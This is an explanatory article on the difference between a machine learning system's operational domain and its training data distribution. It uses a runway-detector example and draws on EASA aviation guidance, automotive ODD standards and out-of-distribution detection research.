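# Operational domain and training data distribution in machine learning assurance

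## What an operational domain is and what a data distribution is

To build a machine learning system, engineers collect examples, such as photographs of runways with the runway marked on each, and an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs fit them. Where such a system helps to land an aircraft or drive a car, its makers must give regulators good reasons to trust it. Assurance is the work of supplying those reasons, and it depends on two descriptions. An operational domain (OD) is a statement of the conditions in which the system has to work, for instance daylight, a minimum visibility and certain types of runway. It sets a boundary on those conditions but does not specify how often each occurs. A training data distribution describes how often different inputs occur in the data from which the system learned, and any boundary it has follows from those frequencies.

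Suppose a company builds a runway detector that takes an image from a camera in the nose of an aircraft on approach and draws a box around the runway. The company states that the detector works for daylight landings with visibility of at least 5 km and the sun at any elevation above the horizon. It trains the detector on 100,000 images, with the sun high in 99,000 of them and low in the other 1,000. Real projects come close to this example.

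### The domain as a set of permitted conditions

Engineers describe a domain through operating parameters, which are conditions that a person can measure or name, such as altitude, sun elevation or road type. Each parameter has a range or list of permitted values. Aviation worked this way long before machine learning. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) works through the example of a flight envelope, which gives the combinations of altitude and Mach number (airspeed divided by the local speed of sound) at which an aircraft type must operate properly. The paper groups the parameters into environmental ones such as wind and temperature, operational ones such as pitch and roll, and ones for system health. The system health parameters, which are easy to forget, determine whether the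 runway detector must keep working after a sensor fails or only while everything is in order.

A real domain close to the invented one comes from Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, who specified the conditions for a vision-based landing system. Six parameters fix where the aircraft is relative to the runway and how it is tilted:

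| Parameter | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

They also required the runway to have the striped marking near its threshold that pilots call the piano, the aircraft to be within the approach region of only one runway, the whole runway to be in the camera's view, and the landing to take place in clear daylight without adverse weather.

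An operational domain can be written as a table in which each row marks a condition as included or excluded. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) adapts such a table from an automotive standard. If a condition is excluded, operators may not use the system in it, or must switch the system off. A condition missing from the table is assumed not to affect the system, and the developers then have to validate that assumption. The invented runway detector has no entry for snow on the ground, so on this reading its developers have assumed that snow makes no difference.

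A list of separate ranges permits every combination of the listed values, which is often too broad. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides a domain into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes the relations between them. For example, a car's smallest turning radius depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. Guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, also lets the range of one parameter depend on the value of another. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes amending draft United Nations guidance on automated driving so that its wording on dependencies covers the values of attributes as well as the attributes themselves.

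Let X be the space of all combinations of parameter values, and let R₁, …, Rᵣ be the conditions that a combination must satisfy. The domain D is the set of points c in X for which every Rᵢ holds. An example from Christensen and colleagues has two parameters with x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. Each parameter can take any value from 0 to 2, so the ranges alone would describe a square. The third condition reduces the square to a triangle of half the area, and the points in the other half are within both ranges but outside D. For the runway detector, D contains every landing with the sun above the horizon and a visibility of 5 km or more. If its makers found that glare and haze together were too much for the camera, they could require at least 8 km whenever the sun is low, which would exclude low-sun landings with visibility from 5 km up to 8 km. Christensen and colleagues consider many such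 relations almost impossible to define in advance where they depend on processes as complex as weather.

The automotive industry calls its version the operational design domain (ODD). The 2021 version of SAE J3016, quoted in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), defines it as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". These include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives the example of a driverless vehicle limited to a set area, daylight and 25 mph. European aviation defines an OD for the whole system and a more detailed ODD for the part that contains machine learning. Werner and colleagues point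 out that the automotive ODD therefore corresponds to the aviation OD.

### Distributions, samples and support

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome or range of outcomes, and the probabilities add up to one. The data distribution, P_data, gives the relative frequencies that a particular way of collecting data produces. The operational distribution, P_op, gives the relative frequencies in actual service. In the runway example, P_data(low sun) is 0.01. P_op(low sun) depends on where and when airlines fly the aircraft, and D does not determine it. A winter timetable into northern airports brings far more low sun than midday flights near the equator.

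Engineers cannot observe a distribution directly, only a sample, which is a finite number of draws from it. Abrecht and colleagues, who work on automated driving at Bosch, distinguish the population distribution in the world from the sample distribution in the training, validation and test sets. Any estimate of performance from a sample has chance error and may also have systematic error. Chance error shrinks as the sample grows. If the true share of low-sun images is 1% and engineers draw 100,000 images independently, the number of low-sun images will be within about 60 of 1,000 roughly 95% of the time. A larger sample does not reduce systematic error in this way. A crew that takes photographs only after lunch will underestimate how common low sun is, however many photographs it takes.

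The support of a distribution is, loosely, the set of outcomes that can occur under it. The exact definition is the smallest closed set with probability one. Support does not depend on frequency, so a distribution with 1% low sun and one with 50% low sun have the same support as long as the same sun elevations can occur in both. Support is the feature of a distribution that most resembles a domain, since both are sets. But the support of P_data can include conditions outside D and omit conditions inside it. Engineers also cannot read the support directly from a sample, because 100,000 images are only 100,000 separate points. To get a region from them, someone has to decide how far each point's neighbourhood extends. Statistical methods for this include the one-class support vector machine and kernel density estimates cut off at a threshold. Christensen and colleagues place their technique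 for building a domain from data in the same family.

Most claims about how well a model will perform on new inputs assume that training examples, test examples and later inputs are all independent draws from the same distribution. This is the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption, which Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) also call the "closed-world assumption" in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. Let ℓ(x) be 1 if the model errs on input x and 0 otherwise, and let R(P) be the average of ℓ(x) when x is drawn from the distribution P. A test set drawn from P_data gives an estimate of R(P_data), but the error rate passengers face in operation is R(P_op). If the two distributions are identical, the test estimates both rates. If they differ, the test result may be too high, too low or right by luck. Werner and colleagues describe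 generalisation, a model's performance on inputs not used in development, as a probabilistic statement that is valid only if the assumption of a common distribution holds.

Either half of the assumption can fail. The distributions differ when a team trains a vision model on daytime images and then deploys it at night. Hodge and colleagues give this as an example of covariate shift, in which the frequencies of the inputs change but the relation between an input and its correct label stays the same. The world can also change after training. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which are absent from many data sets and whose riders a detector would generally classify as pedestrians.

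A lack of independence is harder to notice. Pictures of the same runway resemble one another, so a thousand of them hold much less information than a thousand pictures of different runways. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, met this problem when they trained a runway detector. Their 6,410 training images showed only 22 runways, close to 300 images for each. They put all the images of a given runway into either the training set or the validation set, because randomly splitting individual images would have put near-copies of training images into the validation set and inflated the model's validation results.

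### A requirement and a fact about collection

Under the EASA guidance, the applicant, which is the company seeking approval, defines the operational domain and is responsible for it. Kaakai and colleagues treat the domain as a specification that engineers capture in requirements like any other. Guidance from the University of York on autonomous vehicles calls for evidence that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold and then reaches a safe state. If the evidence for safety within the conditions is too weak, the makers may have to restrict the conditions further. A domain can be too ambitious, too vague or badly chosen, but because it is a specification, no number of training images can show it to be false.

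P_data, by contrast, results from where the crew went and in which season, which camera it used, what the simulator could render and which records somebody threw away. Abrecht and colleagues note that it is also affected by the choice of geographic area and by adding extra examples of rare cases. Some of these choices are deliberate and others are unplanned results of the budget. Either way, the outcome is a matter of fact. If 1,000 of the 100,000 runway images have a low sun, the proportion is 1%, whatever the company wanted. The company can change D by editing a document, but to change P_data it has to collect, discard or reweight images.

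Cappi and colleagues defined an operational domain for landing and developed LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public data set for the same task. Dario and colleagues compared the domain with LARD's 12,212 synthetic training images. Only 7,868 images, about 64%, lay within the domain's six ranges for position and attitude, and Dario and colleagues removed the other 4,344 before training. Cappi and colleagues had reported that the sampled positions span the whole approach region. Both findings can be true, because the positions can cover the whole region and also extend beyond it. The share of images that meet all the domain's conditions may be lower than 64%, because the check covered only geometry.

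A specification can itself contain frequencies, which makes the distinction between requirement and fact a little less clear. Kaakai and colleagues allow a domain description to include distributions of occurrence, and Werner and colleagues add a column for them to the table that covers the learned part of the system. These frequencies are still requirements because they state what the mix of conditions should be, and engineers have to measure separately whether the collected data match.

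### Named conditions and sensor data

People describe operating conditions in terms such as sun elevation and visibility, but the runway detector receives only sensor data, in this case a grid of pixel values. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the ODD distribution, which covers properties of the world such as weather, road features and traffic participants, from the sensor data distribution, which covers pixels or laser scanner point clouds and depends on the state of the world.

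The sensor links the level of conditions to the level of images. An image is x = g(c, u), where c is the named conditions, u is everything that nobody listed (the texture of the asphalt, the buildings behind it, dirt on the lens) and g is the camera with its processing. Because u varies endlessly, a single c yields any number of images. Cappi and colleagues had this problem when they first tried to define their domain in terms of images. They got the infinite set of all images that a camera could see while landing on an extremely large set of runways, a definition they call "unexploitable". The distribution over pixels also depends on the camera. It changes if the company fits a lens with a different focal length, even though D stays the same and so does the 1% share of low sun in new images taken under the same conditions.

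Different conditions can also produce the same image. When an aircraft is 300 m from the runway, the picture may look the same at a visibility of 4 km as at 6 km because the runway is so close, but only the landing at 6 km lies inside D. The picture alone cannot show which landing it came from. Dario and colleagues therefore assumed extra sensors for their domain check, with satellite positioning for the aircraft's location and inertial sensors for its attitude. The check still could not detect artificial fog added to test images, although the written domain excludes fog, because the recorded position and attitude stayed the same and the data set held no weather information.

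Engineers can try to translate operational conditions into properties of the data. Cappi and colleagues suggest turning a weather condition into ranges of contrast and brightness, and they insist that such a translation needs a supporting rationale. Low contrast, for example, can come from mist or from a pale runway in a snowy field. Werner and colleagues want conditions that no sensor measures directly to be included in the specification and the collected data set, even if they affect the model's input only indirectly, as weather affects an image.

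D is a set of named conditions, while P_data and P_op each exist at both levels, as shares of high-sun and low-sun landings and as distributions over pixel grids. To work out the shares from the images, the company needs a record of the conditions for each image, and it can state the figure of 1% only because somebody noted the sun's elevation.

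## How the two come apart and why they are often treated as one

A landing can lie inside or outside D, and its image can be familiar or unfamiliar. An image is familiar if the training set contains many others close to it in the respects that affect the model. Neither fact can be inferred from the other. Dario and colleagues point out that the domain and the in-distribution region (the inputs that could have come from the same distribution as the training data) are in theory unrelated. There are therefore four kinds of landing, and each calls for a different response.

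### Permitted or forbidden, familiar or unfamiliar

A landing at noon in June, with the sun high and 10 km of visibility, is within D, and the training set holds thousands of similar images, so the test results apply and the crew can use the detector's output. The detector may still put the box in the wrong place. Hodge and colleagues describe such gaps within the region a model has supposedly learned, for instance a traffic sign it failed to learn because the developers had chosen the training settings that gave the best overall score. Checking the conditions or the image will not catch such an error. Dario and colleagues assign this task to monitors that examine the model's own behaviour, such as one that raises an alarm when a detected object vanishes between successive frames.

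Now suppose the aircraft lands in January, with the sun just above the horizon and snow on both sides of the runway. D permits this too, because it accepts any sun elevation above the horizon and has no entry for snow. But if all 1,000 low-sun training images came from summer evenings, none of them will resemble a half-cleared runway with pale markings and glare from the snow. The company has said that the detector works in these conditions, so it is responsible for fixing the shortfall. During the flight, a monitor that flags the image can prompt the crew to ignore the box and land by other means. Afterwards, the engineers need to photograph or simulate snowy landings with a low sun, retrain the model and test it again. If they cannot, the company has to rewrite D to exclude such landings. The detector may still cope with snow, since models can generalise to unfamiliar inputs. An alarm is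 therefore only a reason for doubt, and a false one deprives the crew of a working system.

D excludes an approach at night to a floodlit runway, because the sun is below the horizon. Yet floodlights and a long camera exposure can produce an image much like those taken in the last minutes before sunset. The detector may well draw the box around the runway correctly, and a monitor for unusual images would raise no alarm. The crew should still switch the system off, because nobody has analysed the hazards of using it at night, and a good result on one image is weak evidence about the next. The check that the system is inside D has to rely on something other than the image. Here it can use a clock and the aircraft's position, which give the sun's elevation, and Dario and colleagues note that developers can verify and certify monitors built on explicit rules. Adding night images to the training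 set would not make the approach permissible. If the company wants night landings, it has to change D and supply the evidence for the larger domain.

Dario and colleagues draw the in-distribution region wholly inside the domain, reasoning that teams generally collect data to represent a domain specified beforehand. Their diagram therefore leaves out inputs that are in-distribution but outside the domain, although such inputs can still occur in service, as in the floodlit approach.

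A night approach in thick fog to an unlit runway lies outside D and also looks nothing like the training data. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car developed for the European market encountering a Chinese traffic sign, an input that is outside the domain and would usually be unlike the training data too. In such cases the system should disengage, and its engineers have no duty to make it work there. The operator needs to find out why the system was on. A team that tests its monitors only on noon landings and foggy nights will find that a check on the conditions and a check on the images always agree, and may conclude that one of them is enough.

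### Where the confusion comes from

The basic theory of machine learning contains no operational domain. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) observe in *A theory of learning from different domains* that most research assumes a single fixed distribution. If P_data gives no weight to low sun over snow, a detector that fails on every such landing can still have an error rate R(P_data) of 0. If some training images show forbidden landings, errors on them raise R(P_data) although nobody should rely on the system there. A theory with only P in it can describe an input as improbable or as drawn from another distribution, but not as forbidden. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), for example, classes novel driving conditions met by a self-driving car as out-of-distribution examples, a description that fits a permitted road as well as a forbidden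 one.

The word "domain" adds to the confusion because researchers who study how models transfer to new settings use it for a distribution. Ben-David and colleagues define a domain as a distribution over inputs paired with a function that gives each input its correct label, and note that they do not mean the domain of a function. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used for a new user, who receives a different mix of messages. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) defines a domain as an input space, an output space and a probability distribution, and treats two domains as different if any of these differs. "Domain adaptation" is the special case in which only the distribution changes.

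Suppose an airline moves the runway detector from a timetable with 1% low-sun landings to one with 30%, and the landings within each group look just as they did before. The operational domain D is the same as ever. In the vocabulary of transfer learning the detector has moved to a new domain, and Ben-David and colleagues give a measure of how far it has moved:

d₁(P, Q) = 2 sup |P(B) − Q(B)|

Here P and Q are the old and new distributions, and the supremum (the least upper bound) is taken over all events B to which both assign a probability. The difference is largest for the event "low sun", so d₁ = 2 × (0.30 − 0.01) = 0.58. When the correct labels stay the same, the first theorem of Ben-David and colleagues guarantees that the error rate under Q is at most the error rate under P plus d₁. A guarantee that allows a rise of 58 percentage points is too loose to be useful to the airline, and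 Ben-David and colleagues later replace d₁ with a less strict measure that they can estimate from samples. The calculation still shows how much the two uses of the word differ. Anyone who meets "domain shift" in a safety document has to find out whether the flights have left the permitted conditions or whether only the mix of conditions has changed.

A more practical reason the two are treated as one is that teams often choose machine learning because nobody can write the full specification, which Dario and colleagues say is true in most cases. No engineer can list the pixel patterns that make up a runway, so the team supplies labelled pictures instead. Kaakai and colleagues describe the intended behaviour of such a function as inferred from data, rather than specified and programmed as in conventional engineering. Hodge and colleagues call the training data "effectively an encoding of the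 requirements". Because the data are then the only detailed description of the task, teams may be tempted to use them as the description of the operating conditions as well.

But operating conditions, such as "Sun above the horizon, visibility at least 5 km", are much easier to write down than the appearance of a runway. Dario and colleagues accept that engineers can still specify conditions for the whole system in terms of position, velocity and weather. Cappi and colleagues take the term "target operational domain" from an automotive safety standard and use it for the real-world conditions that a system may encounter. Nobody can specify those conditions in full. The designers choose a part of them, as close to the whole as they can, and must make sure that the system is off everywhere else. The company must still state which part it has chosen, even if it has good reason to learn from examples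 because the world is hard to describe.

### What "out of distribution" means

Researchers use "out of distribution" (OOD) for at least four kinds of change, and only one of them takes the runway detector outside its operational domain.

| What has changed | Example for the runway detector | Inside the operational domain? |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of object | A solar farm beside the runway, when no training image shows one | Yes, unless D excludes it |
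| Appearance of known objects | Low sun over snow | Yes |
| Frequencies | Low sun on 30% of landings instead of 1% | Yes, for every landing |
| Permission | A night approach to a floodlit runway | No |

According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most research on detection takes "out-of-distribution" to mean inputs outside the known labels, such as new kinds of object. Some of it also tries to detect changes in appearance, because these usually lower performance. *COOkeD* (2025), on detectors for image classifiers, counts a known class in new lighting or a new style as in distribution, because the classifier ought to recognise it. A company that bought such a detector to guard against glare over snow would have a tool that was not designed to react to glare.

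A change in how often different inputs occur counts as distribution shift under the broadest definition, which covers any difference between training and test in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to represent uncertainty, attributes this definition to recent conceptual work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes "subpopulation shift" among the problems of OOD theory and describes it as a change only in the weights of the groups in the mixture. *Contextures* (2025) defines the same term as a shift in which the support of the new distribution is a subset of the support of the old one. A batch can therefore count as out of distribution even if every input in it could have come from the training distribution.

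In safety engineering, "out of distribution" (OOD) also covers conditions forbidden by the operational design domain (ODD). Hodge and colleagues separate the two meanings in a diagram, where one region is labelled OOD with respect to the model but inside the ODD, and another is labelled OOD with respect to the ODD. Their text nevertheless relies on OOD detection to notice when a system has left its domain. A detector would miss a floodlit night approach unless it also received the time and position. Christensen and colleagues go further and define in-distribution samples as those considered part of the ODD, and OOD samples as those explicitly not part of it.

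A recent railway example shows why it can seem natural to treat the two as one. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likens detecting the limits of an ODD to detecting data drift, which it defines as a significant change in the data distribution since training. The conditions in its example are the image's brightness, a rotation of no more than 30° either way, and a displacement of the photographed piece by at most 5 mm. A program can read all of these from the image, without a clock or position sensor. Even here, the domain check and the drift check can disagree. Suppose the training images show all permitted rotations equally often and every piece now arrives turned by 25°. The distribution has changed significantly, but no image is outside the domain. A single piece turned by 35° is outside the domain but hardly changes the distribution.

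Even with one agreed meaning, judging a single image would be a problem because one image has no frequency. A common approach is to estimate the probability density at that image and reject it if the density is low. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) explains why this can go wrong. In a Gaussian distribution with many dimensions, nearly all samples lie in a thin shell around the centre, although the density is highest at the centre. With 10,000 independent coordinates of variance 1, about the number of pixels in a small greyscale picture, almost every sample is between 98 and 102 units from the centre. A picture at the exact centre would resemble none of the samples despite having the highest density, so a lack of similar training images does not imply a low density. *Position* cites further work which found that many detectors wrongly treat a model's uncertainty,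 or the distance between features, as a real difference between distributions.

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that the ambiguity of "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is risky because people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general. They propose four types, transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions, and want researchers to state which shifts a result covers. In a safety case, this would help with unfamiliar images. A forbidden condition needs a separate entry, because it is forbidden by a company decision and not by a relation between two distributions.

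### Whether frequencies belong in a domain

Some engineers would combine the two descriptions by adding frequencies to the domain definition. EASA's guidance already refers to the "range and distribution" of operating parameters. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) calls careful characterisation of the input probabilities a key requirement when defining the ODD, because the probability of failure depends on them.

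Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates the point with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has roughly three dogs for every four cats, and on that mix the classifier scores 90.7%. Both testers ran their tests correctly, but a German customer needs the 90.7% figure. Wiesbrock therefore proposes adding a probability for each part into which an ontology divides the domain. An ordinary ontology records logical relations, so it cannot express that summer is usually warmer than winter.

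The arithmetic is right, but it does not determine where the frequencies should be recorded. All three mixes contain the same permitted inputs, photographs of dogs and cats. The ratio of three to four is a fact about Germany. In a country with equal numbers of each, the same classifier with the same list of permitted inputs would score 90%. A tester needs both the list and the ratio to predict accuracy, but that is not a reason to combine them. Software reliability offers a precedent for recording frequencies separately. *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) describes Musa's "operational profile", which lists the types of run a program performs and the probability of each.

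A customer who doesn't know the ratio of cats to dogs still knows that the accuracy must lie between 85% and 95%, so one who needs only 80% doesn't need the ratio. The worst-case figure of 85% still depends on frequencies within each group. If the testers photographed mostly Labradors, it may not hold in a country where most dogs are terriers.

One argument against including frequencies in an operational domain is that a monitor cannot check them at a single moment. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) also treats an operational domain as a set of permitted combinations of values. A monitor can compare the values that a vehicle's sensors measure at a given time and place with that set. For example, it can confirm that a landing with the sun 3° above the horizon satisfies "sun above the horizon", but one landing cannot satisfy or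 breach "low sun on 1% of landings", because that condition describes many landings together.

This objection is correct for one flight but not for a fleet. If the true share is 1% and landings are independent, 1,000 landings will usually include between 4 and 16 with a low sun. An airline that recorded 14 would be within the expected range, but 150 would show that the mix had changed. Frequencies can therefore be a verifiable requirement. But verification takes months of records, and the result gives a crew on approach no reason to switch the detector off.

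Opponents of inclusion can also object that if the 1% share of low-sun landings were part of the definition, an airline that moved its flights to winter mornings would leave the domain even though D permits every one of those flights. There would be no particular landing to cancel. This does follow, and researchers in transfer learning accept it, because they treat a change in distribution alone as enough to make a new domain. But the airline's safety may have changed. Suppose the detector misses 1 runway in 1,000 when the sun is high and 1 in 50 when it is low. Raising the share of low-sun landings from 1% to 30% raises the overall miss rate from about 0.12% to 0.67%, and a company that checked only whether each landing was within D would not notice. Supporters of inclusion could also allow a tolerance, such as low sun on at most 5% of landings, so that minor timetable changes would not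 matter, though this would still limit the timetable rather than any one landing.

Each side can therefore accept the other's point if the company keeps D as a set and records the expected frequencies in a separate statement linked to it. The system must disengage when it leaves D. If the actual frequencies depart from the expected ones, somebody must recalculate the failure rate and, if it is too high, improve the detector or restrict its use. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) follows much the same order for an aviation system. It starts with the ODD definition, then identifies a target distribution for each relevant parameter and compares the data set with it.

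Separate targets for each parameter do not determine how often conditions occur together. A data set with low sun in 10% of its images and snow in 10% may show both together in 10% of the images or in none. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* handles combinations with a separate check of whether the data cover pairs of parameter values. Wiesbrock instead asks engineers to describe the dependencies between parameters as functions, which algorithms then use to compute the probabilities of the combinations.

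When engineers derive a domain from data, it is hard to keep the frequency of conditions from affecting it. Christensen and colleagues discard repeated records before building their domain, so that common conditions do not distort its shape. But they set the cut-off for membership using held-out records that keep their original frequencies. The cut-off gives a new record from the same distribution at most a fixed probability of falling outside the domain, which was 10% in their aviation tests. If low-sun landings made up 1% of the records, a domain built this way could exclude all of them and still meet the 10% limit.

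## From operating conditions to data requirements in European aviation guidance

European aviation guidance starts from a written domain and works towards the data. EASA set out the steps in its Concept Paper on machine learning, whose Issue 02 appeared in March 2024. They belong to what the agency calls learning assurance, the planned activities that justify confidence in a function learned from data. The paper lists numbered objectives for the applicant and, for many of them, an "anticipated means of compliance", a method by which the applicant could show that it has met the objective. It applies to systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and only to models that stop learning before approval. EASA does not present it as definitive guidance. Six of the objectives lead from operating conditions to a claim about performance:

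| Objective | What the applicant should produce | Example for the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| CO-04 | A concept of operations, including the OD of the whole system | Daylight landings with visibility of at least 5 km |
| DA-03 | The parameters of the ODD, traced to those of the OD where possible | The same conditions, plus image brightness and blur |
| DA-04 | Data quality requirements | A minimum number of images for each combination of conditions |
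| DM-01 | Data collected in accordance with the ODD and the quality requirements | Photographs from flights chosen to supply those combinations |
| DM-07 | Verification of the data | Counts and statistical tests |
| LM-04 | Numerical bounds on generalisation | A limit on the gap between the error rates in development and in service |

### Two domains for one system

A concept of operations describes, from the users' viewpoint, who uses the system, which tasks they share with it and how typical scenarios unfold, including those in which it performs badly. The operational domain (OD) gives the conditions for these scenarios. EASA considers aircraft makers' existing way of recording operating conditions too informal for learned functions. The OD is also too coarse for choosing data. Under Objective DA-03, the applicant should therefore define an operational design domain (ODD) for the ML constituent,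 the unit that holds one or more learned models together with their data processing. Some ODD parameters, such as camera contrast or blur from vibration, have no counterpart in the OD.

The ranges in the ODD can be narrower than those in the OD. If the runway detector is unreliable in combined low sun and haze, the company can exclude that combination from the ODD and leave the OD as it is, as long as other equipment guides the aircraft on such landings. Otherwise, the company has to narrow the OD too.

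EASA also suggests that a team could stop revising the ODD once the model meets its performance requirements, which makes the domain depend partly on how well training went. A team could exclude the conditions in which the model failed testing and report an excellent score on the remaining images. EASA partly guards against this by warning that returning to earlier steps after testing may invalidate the test set and require a new one.

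In exceptional cases, an ODD range can be wider than the OD range if this improves the model. For example, photographs taken just after sunset might help the runway detector work when the sun is just above the horizon. The wider ODD range would allow these photographs in the training data, but the OD would still exclude landings after sunset.

Werner and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), applied these steps to PYCASX, an experimental system that advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. The system uses neural networks to compress large tables of precalculated advice. The OD permits altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, but the network for vertical manoeuvres needs only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. Each aircraft may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, so the difference can change by up to 10,000 feet per minute. The network considers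 encounters up to 60 seconds ahead, so the ODD range for the difference is −10,000 to 10,000 feet. The ODD omits latitude and longitude because they do not affect the advice, and terrain because a separate warning system deals with it.

Werner and colleagues add the pilot's reaction time to the ODD as a parameter with one permitted value, 0 seconds, which they took from earlier research. They also assume that satellite positioning has no error. Taken literally, their ODD excludes every flight with a human pilot, since no human reacts in 0 seconds. These values are acceptable in a demonstration of the method, but an applicant would have to replace them with realistic ranges and collect data that covers those ranges.

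### Completeness

The data quality requirements under DA-04 include accuracy, resolution, labelling, traceability to the source, applicability to the period of use, completeness and representativeness. EASA calls a data set complete if it covers the entire ODD space sufficiently, as the applicant's own requirements specify. The applicant therefore decides how much data is enough and has to justify that decision. Stefani (2026) sees a fundamental engineering gap between the usual description of an ODD, often just a list, and a practical demonstration that the data cover it.

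One method that EASA describes is to divide the domain into hypercubes, which are boxes with as many dimensions as there are operating parameters. Engineers split the range of each parameter into intervals, form every combination of intervals and count the data points in each box. With two parameters the boxes are the cells of a table. The 100,000 runway images might fall into them as follows:

| | Visibility from 5 to 10 km | Visibility above 10 km |
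|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 0 | 1,000 |
| High sun | 9,000 | 90,000 |

The count shows no images of low sun with moderate visibility, although D permits landings in those conditions. Checking one parameter at a time would miss this gap, because the data set contains both low and high sun and both levels of visibility. If each box requires 500 images, the company needs 500 more, all of this combination.

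The result depends on how finely the engineers divide each range. If they treat all sun elevations as one interval, the empty box disappears even though they have added no images. Finer division quickly produces more boxes than they can fill. Dividing each of the six position and attitude parameters that Cappi and colleagues used into ten intervals would give a million boxes, and 100,000 images could occupy at most a tenth of them. A full box can also lack variety, since 500 images of one runway count the same as 500 images of different runways.

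EASA also suggests principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most and plots the points along two or three of them. The points should fill the plot evenly. Empty areas may indicate missing data, and clusters may indicate an excess that the team should thin out, though thinning covers no new conditions. The plot is a weaker check on completeness than counting boxes, because a condition missing from all the data may not leave a gap. If none of the photographs contains snow, for example, snow doesn't affect the directions of greatest variation.

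### Representativeness

For representativeness, the question is whether conditions occur in the right proportions. EASA names several standard tests for simple quantities such as altitude, time of day or image brightness. The chi-square test compares the number of observations in each group, O, with the number expected, E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Suppose the airline's timetable implies low sun on 1% of landings. A sample of 1,000 images should then contain about 10 with low sun and 990 with high sun. If it contains 16 and 984, χ² is 3.6 + 0.04 = 3.64. With two groups, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The sample therefore passes at the usual threshold, even though its share of low sun is 60% too high. A set of 100,000 images with 1,100 low-sun images gives χ² = 10.1 and fails, although its share is only 10% too high. The test measures the strength of the evidence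 for a difference, and a large sample can give strong evidence of a trivial one. The company should therefore decide beforehand how large a difference it can tolerate. EASA similarly advises applicants to set requirements for a technique before choosing it, so that they do not justify a convenient choice afterwards.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test applies to continuous quantities such as sun elevation. It compares two cumulative curves, one for the data and one for the expected distribution. Each curve shows the share of images below a given elevation. The test statistic is the largest vertical gap between the curves.

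EASA warns that these tests may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background as a parameter. As an alternative, it refers to the distribution discriminator from its 2020 report with Daedalean, a company whose visual landing guidance system is one of the Concept Paper's examples. A discriminator is a function that takes a data set and returns the probability that the set is in distribution. This probability must be high for sets that are in distribution and low for sets that are not. Engineers can check both requirements with unlabelled images, which are much cheaper than labelled ones.

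The conclusions the company can draw from the discriminator depend on the examples used to build and check it. If the runway company uses its summer photographs as in-distribution examples and night photographs as out-of-distribution examples, the discriminator may satisfy both requirements, but its output for a photograph taken on a snowy morning would still be undetermined. It would also compare new data with the summer photographs rather than with images from actual service. To test whether its data represent service conditions, the company needs images from service, and it may have few before approval.

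EASA also presents the discriminator as a check on completeness, but a data set can closely match the service distribution and still be incomplete. If a permitted combination of conditions occurs once in a million landings, a random sample of 100,000 landings will probably not include it.

### Trials of the methods

EASA commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) to find out which methods work. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out between May 2022 and May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU funding, according to EASA. Issue 02 of the Concept Paper came out two months before the project ended. It relies on interim results, and EASA expected the final report to provide further means of compliance.

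EASA's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), covers three uses of machine learning. The first transcribes air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with a target of at most 10% of words wrong despite noise, fast speech and accents that include French and Chinese. The second detects lightning damage and dents in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. The third is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, in which a neural network must completely reproduce the lookup tables.

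The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and used them to organise more than 80 academic and industrial references. It selected the methods that seemed applicable and tried them on small practice data sets, then on larger sets for similar tasks and finally on the three aviation cases. Methods for tables and images gave useful information, but those for speech, which worked on numerical representations of the recordings, did not.

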